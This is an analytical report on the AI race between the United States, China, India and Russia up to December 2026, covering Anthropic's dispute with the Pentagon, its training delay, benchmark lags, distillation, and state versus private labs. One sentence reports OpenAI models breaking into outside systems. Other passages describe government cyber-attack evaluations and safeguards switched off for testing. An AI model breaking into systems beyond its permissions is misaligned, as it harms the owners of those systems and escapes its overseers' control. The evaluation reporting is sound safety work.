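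Writing new rules can also sometimes spread a technology faster than removing old ones. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points out in the same forum that driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, but only six American cities have allowed a commercial service. American companies such as Waymo began testing years earlier, but driverless cars need new rules on liability and insurance before they can carry passengers, and Chinese officials wrote these rules sooner. Chatbots don't need this kind of permission in the United States, so Zhang's argument applies less to general-purpose models.

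The American plan describes the "geostrategic value" of open models but leaves companies to build them. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026. Like Alibaba, it can earn money from such models through its cloud business.

Neither plan sets a date for AGI. In the United States, predictions about when it will arrive come from the labs. Johanna Costigan notes that Sam Altman called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, a month after Dario Amodei predicted something equivalent within one to two years. She argues that Americans discuss AGI largely in reaction to such statements, whereas in China officials frame the discussion.

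### The Pentagon bars Anthropic

Anthropic let the American military use Claude, but its contracts prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and officials then ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion.

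The Pentagon also objected that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and parameters. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad, and a senior official concluded that the company might disable its software. Anthropic answered that it had no hidden way to switch Claude off and that the episode was a misunderstanding.

The Pentagon had designated the company under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. On August 27 a federal court in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which covers defence procurement. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

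The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that because the law lists acts such as sabotage, it covers secret and hostile interference, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

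The judges in Washington wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California decision because the definitions differ, but Anthropic sees a conflict. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

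Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better, but the majority identified a real difficulty. Any army that relies on a closed model depends on the company that updates it, even if both are American. The same dependence leads other governments to want a sovereign model. An open-weight model on the Pentagon's own machines would avoid this dependence, though it would probably be less capable.

Anthropic has kept growing despite the designation. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company held its record IPO while the ban was in force. A lab that earned most of its money from the government would have found it much harder to refuse.

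### A training run that Anthropic postponed

In November 2026 Anthropic decided on its own to postpone the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted more time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as people intend. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called it "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

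The six-week delay matters more than it would have a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the company would normally make as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in twelve. But the delay applies only to pre-training, so Anthropic can still improve its existing models.

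Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved as well, so a company could no longer decide alone whether to train or release them.

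Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would suit it better than its competitors. A large company can afford inspectors more easily than a small one. The delay is some evidence that he means what he writes, because no competitor had to join in. It does not seem to have worried investors, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it.

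In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The same day, Trump gathered the heads of the leading companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

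The one-page accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed it four days after his company lost in the appeals court, and told reporters it was only "a start".

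## How far apart the models are: tests across countries up to December 2026

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found it level with the best model American companies were selling three months earlier. Other measurements from 2026 put leading Chinese models two to eight months behind US models. Indian and Russian models are probably more than a year behind, although there is much less evidence on them.

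### Turning a score into months

A model's lag on a test is the time from when a leading American model first scored at least as high to the model's own release.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives these scores for three models:

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
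| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 |

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was released on November 18 and Kimi K2.6 on April 20, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

Counting from Gemini 3 Pro in November probably makes the lag too short, because that model was better than Kimi K2.6 and Google may have reached Kimi's level earlier. Counting from GPT-5 gives 256 days, or more than eight months, which is too long because GPT-5 was worse than Kimi. A straight line between the two American scores reaches Kimi's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of almost seven months. scaling01 describes the same choice in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit smooth lines to all the data.

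The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. The average lag across many models is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one model.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, a figure from Stanford HAI's AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages depend on where the scale starts, so a small one can correspond to a large gap in ability. On Epoch AI's scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 is only 20% behind GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.6 was still 1.2% behind Gemini 3 Pro five months after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

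### The newest scores

Artificial Analysis, the company that tested Sarvam's models, sometimes changes the tests in its main index. Raschka therefore used the company's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

| Model | Developer | Score | Closed model that got there first | Days behind on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 368 | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
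| Ergo | Amazon | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The lag was 52 days on October 23, when Moonshot first released the model. The same method gives 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

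Ergo outperforms the American open-weight models, so the better model to download and adapt currently comes from China. American companies lead overall because of their closed models.

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. It also reports that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The first average covers three years and the second covers part of one year, for different groups of models, so they cannot establish Yap's claim that China's lag fell from seven months to four during 2026, although China may well have gained ground.

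METR, the nonprofit evaluator mentioned earlier, measures ability in hours of human work. It finds out how long tasks take skilled people, and then how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is:

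5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, also reports that open models double their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But this forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time. If open models really doubled their task length every 5 months, catching up would take more than three and a half years.

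### What government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task from the pattern of successes and failures:

odds of success = 10^((a − d) / 400)

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated its ability at 800, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. With this 460-point gap, on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

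Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. These are some of the scores behind that judgement, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 |
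| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| PUMaC 2024, high-school competition mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

GPT-5.5 scores almost twice as high as either Chinese model on PortBench. The mathematics results alone would suggest that China had caught up, because all three models get nearly everything right, but for the same reason that test no longer measures the difference between them.

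Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test of 41 tasks, it never ran code of its own choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20.

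These results reflect several years of progress since the Chinese models of 2023, but the leading American models can still do much that Kimi K3 can't. The test network had no defenders, so even a complete attack on it does not mean that the model could break into a well-run company.

CAISI's results call for caution because it belongs to a government that competes with China. But it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and British testers found a similar gap in hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 narrow tasks. Recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer in simulated attacks that need many steps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that estimate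 on GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

### Where India and Russia come in

CAISI's comparisons cover only American and Chinese models, so Indian and Russian models have to be placed less directly.

Artificial Analysis gave India's Sarvam 105B little more than half the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8, which OpenAI's o3-mini had passed by January 31, 2025. Sarvam launched its model on February 18, 2026, so it would have been more than a year behind the frontier even if it had equalled gpt-oss-120b, as Sarvam's own tests roughly suggested. Artificial Analysis's score puts it further back. BharatGen tested Param2 only against small foreign models, so those results are little help in judging its distance from the frontier.

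The best available indication for Russia is the score of Qwen3-235B, the Chinese model on which Yandex's Alice AI is built. Epoch AI gives the July 2025 version 145.8, which OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025, almost 20 months ago. Alice AI could be better than that if Yandex's training improved its general abilities, or if the company has since switched to a newer base model. Sber's own tests of GigaChat are no better a guide, and rankings on Russian-language leaderboards mostly reflect how well a model handles Russian. None of this supports the lag of six to eight months mentioned in the Russian press, which would put Russian models level with China's by CAISI's measure.

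### Why the estimates disagree

The same two Chinese models get very different lags from different testers.

| Source of the scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own results | 2 months | 2 months or less (programming) |
| Artificial Analysis's main index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's hacking tests | Up to 7 months | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's full set of tests | 8 months | 6 months |

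*How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb is the source of the Artificial Analysis row. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 only two months earlier.

Estimates of the gap differ partly because developers could see some of the tests and not others. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The questions in a public test can end up in training data, as with HumanEval. Developers can also train a model on similar tasks, which is a legitimate way to improve it, but the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar work. On PortBench, a private test, GLM-5.2 scored about 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

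This difference may arise because private tests measure skills that Chinese labs have worked on less, so it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Either way, a customer whose problems are not on any public test should expect the longer lag.

Tests also go out of date as models get close to full marks, so SemiAnalysis divides the years since 2022 into eras and compares the models of each era on the tests that mattered then. Any long-running chart of the gap depends on how its makers joined old tests to new ones.

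Most of these comparisons measure peak ability, regardless of price. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Kimi K3's published scores come from its highest effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than similar tests of its American rivals. He guesses that it was about six months behind and that it does better on tests than in practical work. Comparisons that take cost into account can favour China, though, and cost matters more to a company that sorts invoices than which model leads on PortBench. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

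CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. The public versions refuse more requests, so for a hacker the practical gap between the two countries' models would be smaller than the gap in scores.

Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true American lead is probably longer, since Anthropic, for example, uses new models in its own research before customers get them, though Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. Comparisons of open models with closed ones also leave out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

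The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Mowshowitz wrote of Kimi K3 that the lag was shorter than before but "the months are denser now". Raschka's scores support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points ahead of Ergo, which corresponds to 84 days of American progress over the summer. It is 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, but that corresponds to only 93 days. A Chinese lab could therefore shorten its lag, measured in months, even as its models fall further behind in what they can do.

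### The dispute over distillation

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The two governments had already argued about distillation in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where US Commerce Department officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no firm commitment.

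Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competing model, so much of the dispute is about breach of contract and whether that also counts as theft.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several agents on programming problems.

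A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a lab pays an American company once for the answer to a hard question and can then reuse it for training. Chinese government documents encourage distillation because it makes AI cheaper for factories, but they don't tell companies to copy American models.

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their account, since the US government wants to justify tighter controls and people close to Chinese labs don't want to credit the labs' success to OpenAI.

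The documents prove that distillation is common in China, but they contain less evidence about the best models. The papers described above mostly concern small models or academic projects, and no lab has published how much output from American models was used to train Kimi K3 or V4 Pro.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, released almost six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0, with about an eleventh of the computing power. The 2024 estimate is that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance two- to sixfold a year. At that rate, almost six months of progress would have reduced what Moonshot needed by a factor of only about 1.4 to 2.3.

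Distillation is an obvious possible explanation for the rest, but not the only one. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may have trained less efficiently than it could have. Training efficiency can vary widely. xAI used some 86 times as many operations to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

The timing suggests that distillation explains only part of Moonshot's progress. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was released 52 days after it. In that time Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers and used them in post-training, but it could hardly have pre-trained a new model of that size on them. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges its post-training to be closer to the American level than its pre-training. This is what we would expect if distillation helps mainly in the later stages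 and the lab does the rest itself. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had also learned to reason largely without a teacher model.

On balance, the developers' account fits the evidence better than the official's, but distillation has probably saved the Chinese labs a good deal of money.

### What each answer means for a lab that wants to lead

If the US official is right, a lab that relies on distillation can get close to the frontier but will have trouble passing it, because it trains on the output of the models it wants to beat. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. OpenAI and Anthropic could also slow such a lab down by closing suspicious accounts or showing less of their models' reasoning, and its lag would then grow even if it bought more chips.

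If the developers' side is right, Chinese labs would lose some data and time if their access were cut off, but they would not be stopped. Above all, they would need more compute to run their own methods at American scale. Stopping distillation would then protect the American lead less than limiting chip sales does.

In both cases, leading takes more resources than following. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A follower can see which tasks have become possible and buy examples of good answers. Once it takes the lead, it has to discover the next advance through its own experiments, which already use most of a lab's research compute. A lab that reached the frontier with a tenth of its rivals' computing power is therefore unlikely to stay there without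 more.

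## State-led and private labs side by side

Comparing a state-led developer with a private one in the same country is a fairer test of state ownership than comparing Sber with OpenAI, because both developers face the same laws and export controls. Russia is also short of chips, electricity and specialists, which makes it hard to attribute differences between Sber and OpenAI to ownership. China, Russia and India each have a state-led and a private developer to compare, but no public body in the United States trains models to compete with the leading labs.

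| Developer | Money | Computing power | Who sets the goals | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Mostly public; no reliable total | – | Its own leaders, within state priorities | Over 200 open models; papers in Nature and Science |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund, then about 155 billion yuan in 2026 | About 12,000 Nvidia chips by 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | V3, R1 and V4 |
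| Sber | The bank's profits | Its own Nvidia supercomputers | Its managers, under a state majority owner | A 702-billion-parameter model trained from scratch |
| Yandex | Its earnings | 800 A100s for YaLM 100B in 2022 | Its managers, under owners the government approved | Alice AI, built on Alibaba's Qwen |
| BharatGen | Public grants and computing | About 512 H100s for 24 days | A university consortium with a public task | Param2, 17 billion parameters |
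| Sarvam | $345 million from investors in 2026, plus subsidised computing | 2.3 times Param2's operations for its largest model | Its founders | Sarvam 105B |

### The Beijing institutes and DeepSeek

BAAI, which trained Wu Dao, now concentrates on AI that understands the physical world. Zhang (2026), in *China’s BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*, reports that BAAI expects the whole field to do the same and to focus less on making models larger. The forecast may be right, but it also suits BAAI, which probably cannot buy as many chips as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

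In June 2025 BAAI released RoboBrain 2.0, an open-source model meant to act as the brain of humanoid robots, according to The Express Tribune (2025). In January 2026 Nature published BAAI's research on Emu3, which predicts the next piece of an image or video in the way a language model predicts the next piece of a text. BAAI also worked with Tsinghua University to develop Brainμ, a model that analyses recordings of brain activity, and their work appeared in Science, according to Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), a BAAI press release.

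At its conference in June 2026, BAAI presented Physis-v0.1, a world model that predicts what will happen next in a physical scene, such as whether a falling cup will break. CGTN (2026) repeats the academy's description of it as the world's first general world foundation model. Whether it was the first depends on what "general" means, because Nvidia released what it called world foundation models in January 2025.

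The academy's most useful work for private labs may be FlagOS, its software for running models on many kinds of chip. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) reports that FlagOS let users run DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 on several makers' chips from the day of release. A chipmaker has little reason to write software that helps its competitors, so this is a sensible job for a public institute.

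BAAI reports more than a billion downloads of its models. Programs often download the same small model repeatedly, so the total is a poor measure of the number of users. None of the models BAAI presented in June competes with DeepSeek V4 as a general-purpose assistant.

BAAI's budget is hard to establish. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, which manages the city's new research institutes, spent 11.1 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in 2025, according to its *2025年度部门决算（公开）*. That total included 5.3 billion yuan for basic research and 3.0 billion for applied research. BAAI may also get money from elsewhere, but the commission's entire spending was a fourteenth of what DeepSeek raised in 2026.

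Public money has spared BAAI from having to earn a quick profit, and High-Flyer's trading profits have done the same for DeepSeek. At DeepSeek, Liang put most of his chips and staff into one line of language models. BAAI works on robots, brain recordings, drug discovery and chip software at once, which is good for research but leaves fewer resources for any one model. Neither BAAI nor BIGAI, the other Beijing institute, has produced a leading language model.

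The contrast between public and private labs is also weakened by the public resources that private labs use. State-linked investors put almost 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek in 2026. According to The Economist, none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China, so they had trained at Chinese universities, which are mostly public. Private developers can also get local public vouchers for computing, which MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* puts at 1 million to 10 million yuan a year for each organisation. The maximum, equal to $1.4 million, would cover only a quarter of the cost of V3's final training run.

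People and ideas also move from the institutes to companies. Wu Dao's researchers, for example, went on to lead Z.ai and Moonshot, which does not fit Murphy's complaint in the DigiChina forum that Chinese companies leave state research unused.

### Sber and Yandex

In Russia, state-controlled Sber has done more independent work than Yandex, which built its best-known model on Qwen. Sber had a large bank's profits to spend and could expect ministries to favour a fully Russian model. Yandex has more to gain from releasing a good product quickly.

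Sber's model may not be better for users, however. No independent test clearly shows which company's assistant is stronger, and there are no reliable figures for what each spends on models.

Yandex and Sber also differ less in ownership than the terms "private" and "state-led" suggest, because the government approved the investors who own Yandex, and almost half of Sber belongs to shareholders other than the state.

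State support has not been enough to make other Russian technology companies strong. Kiselev points to VK, which runs the country's main social network. Its shares have lost more than 80% of their value in five years, despite state support and little competition. The war and sanctions hurt many Russian shares, so the fall does not prove that state support harmed VK.

### BharatGen and Sarvam

The Indian developers Sarvam and BharatGen launched their models within weeks of each other. Sarvam already sells its models to companies, but BharatGen does not yet consider its model, Param2, ready for real products.

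It is harder to say how much better Sarvam's model is, because the same OpenAI model scored very differently in the two developers' own tests.

Public computing complicates the comparison between Sarvam and BharatGen more than any other. The Takshashila Institution lists both among the recipients of the IndiaAI Mission's subsidies. The state pays part of Sarvam's computing bill, and investors pay for much of the rest. Sarvam's customers also give it a reason to keep improving a model after launch. BharatGen has a broader, less commercial task, and it published what went into its training data, which helps other Indian teams.

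Ownership alone does not explain the results, since the private developer did better in China and India but the state-controlled one trained the larger model in Russia. DeepSeek, Sber and Sarvam all had funding that let them give one team a lot of computing power.

### Does government money find good AI companies?

A government can invest in many companies and hope that some succeed, rather than run a lab itself. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this approach, examined 1,863 Chinese government funds. The funds had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023 and had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies since 2000.

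These funds usually invest through other funds, so the researchers used company records to trace the money through up to four layers of ownership until it reached a business that makes something. They identified AI companies by searching business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "robotics" and "big data". They judged each company by counting its major AI software products before and after the investment.

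Private funds chose companies that already looked stronger. At the time of investment, these companies had produced three times as much software as those that government funds chose. But the government-backed companies then grew faster, by about 500% by the end of 2023.

The growth rate makes the government funds look better than they should, because their companies started from a lower base. For example, a government-backed company that has one product when it receives investment and grows by 500% ends with six, while a privately backed company that starts with three and grows by only 300% ends with twelve. In the actual data, privately backed companies also ended with more software in total.

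Government funds were also spread more evenly across the country than private ones, which were concentrated on the rich coast. This supports the idea that officials can find good companies where private investors rarely look. Companies backed by a fund from their own region did better than those backed by an outside fund, but this was also true of private funds.

In 4,115 cases, a company received both government and private investment, and the government money came first in about 71% of them. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly, especially if it had little software to show. Beraja and colleagues interpret the fund's choice as a signal that the company suits future policy. But government funds may invest in companies earlier than private investors do, and private investors may follow because official backing brings contracts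 and connections.

A bigger problem with treating the results as a test of officials' judgement is that only about a fifth of the government funds' investments in AI companies were direct. The rest went through another fund, whose managers may have chosen the company. The study shows that companies with state money often grew, but it provides much less evidence about who was responsible for that growth.

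It also cannot show what would have happened without the money, and counting software products does not measure their quality. The authors warn that officials' wide discretion invites corruption, and that nobody has shown that the returns justify the cost. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* describes widespread corruption and waste in China's earlier chip funds, but argues that the state has since changed its methods.

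Two studies that Beraja and colleagues cite have stronger designs. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) showed Chinese fund managers profiles of hypothetical investors whose government ties were varied at random. The managers generally preferred investors without such ties, mainly because they feared political interference, and the best-performing managers disliked the ties most. If founders feel the same way, government funds will tend to get companies that more popular investors have turned down. DeepSeek was able to accept state money while making most of its investors give up their votes.

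*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared American start-ups that narrowly won or missed government grants for energy research. A small early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital. The grant seems to have helped by paying for a prototype, not by impressing investors. This is encouraging for modest public support, but it may not apply to large language models, which cost far more than an energy prototype.

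China's government funds are meant to invest for the long term, with lifetimes of 15 to 20 years. But ChinaTalk reports that companies often face demands for returns within three to five years, because local officials change posts that often and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also contain a clause that can force the company to buy back an investor's shares if it misses a target. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Liang did not have to accept such terms, which would deter most people from risking their savings on an AGI lab.

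The 9,623 AI companies in the study received $184 billion, an average of about $19 million each. That amount is useful to a maker of factory software. It would pay for V3's final training run three times over, but not for the research that led to it. The evidence therefore supports the view that government funds can create many ordinary AI companies, but it provides very little basis for judging whether they can create a frontier lab.

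### What four countries spend in a year

The table uses the closest annual figures available. Stanford HAI provides the private ones, which cover investment in AI companies.

| Country | Public money | Private investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $5.86 billion in federal grants, contracts and similar agreements, 2024 | $285.88 billion |
| China | About $7.8 billion from government venture funds, yearly average from 2000 to mid-2023 | $12.41 billion |
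| India | About $89 million from the IndiaAI Mission, 2025–26 | $4.09 billion |
| Russia | No comparable figure | Probably under $1 billion |

These are the conversions:

- United States: 5.05 + 0.69 + 0.12 = $5.86 billion
- China: $184 billion / 23.5 years = $7.8 billion
- India: ₹800 crore is ₹8 billion, and 8 billion / 90 = $89 million

Russia is not among the 15 countries with the most private investment, and the last of them, Sweden, had $0.97 billion. A Russian total would also leave out most of Sber's spending, because what the bank pays its own engineers is not money raised from investors.

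The public figures measure different things. The American figure includes ordinary research grants, while the Chinese one covers only shares bought through funds and is averaged over a period that includes years when there was almost no AI industry. Beraja and colleagues also cite estimates of up to $10 billion for Chinese state AI research in 2018 and $5.6 billion a year for government purchases of AI. Adding all three Chinese figures gives about $23 billion, four times the American sum. The comparison is rough at best, but it suggests the Chinese state spends considerably more on AI than the American one.

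The 23-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese private investment exaggerates the American lead. The figures leave out what large companies spend from their own earnings and seem to omit many Chinese deals. Stanford HAI counts 161 newly funded AI companies in China in 2025, not many more than India's 108. Yet ChinaTalk reports that Chinese robotics start-ups alone had 610 funding rounds, worth about $7 billion, in the first nine months of that year.

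The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) puts the city's share of China's AI financing at just over 30% in the first half of 2026, which implies a national total of roughly 317 billion yuan, or $47 billion. That is nearly four times Stanford HAI's figure for the whole of 2025, which is another reason for caution. Some of the increase is real, because DeepSeek and others raised so much in 2026, but the city may also count stock-market listings. Rhodium Group's estimate that China spends 15–20% as much as the United States on AI infrastructure is a better guide to the gap, which is still large. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was more than three times the Chinese total in the table.

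### Where leading researchers train and work

The best long-running data on AI researchers come from NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference. MacroPolo, a former American think tank, traced the careers of researchers with papers there in 2019 and 2022. The Economist did the same for the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 people. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives more of the earlier results.

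| Share of researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | About a third | 58% | 68% |

China has gained AI researchers mainly because new graduates stay in the country. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there six years later and only ten had moved back to China. A few returnees can matter a great deal, though, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot.

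American institutions still depend heavily on this group. About 35% of their authors at the 2025 conference had a first degree from China, and the same share had one from the United States. The Economist also found that 15% of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list includes designers and managers, so the share among researchers may be higher.

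Counts of conference papers probably understate American skill at training frontier models. Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their best work secret.

India and Russia are far behind on the same measure. The Economist's chart shows 2,152 leading researchers in China, 1,810 in the United States, 28 in India and 10 in Russia. India trains many more than 28. In 2019, 11% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from India. Stanford HAI finds that India now attracts more top AI authors and inventors than it loses, so its shortage may ease, though from a very low base.

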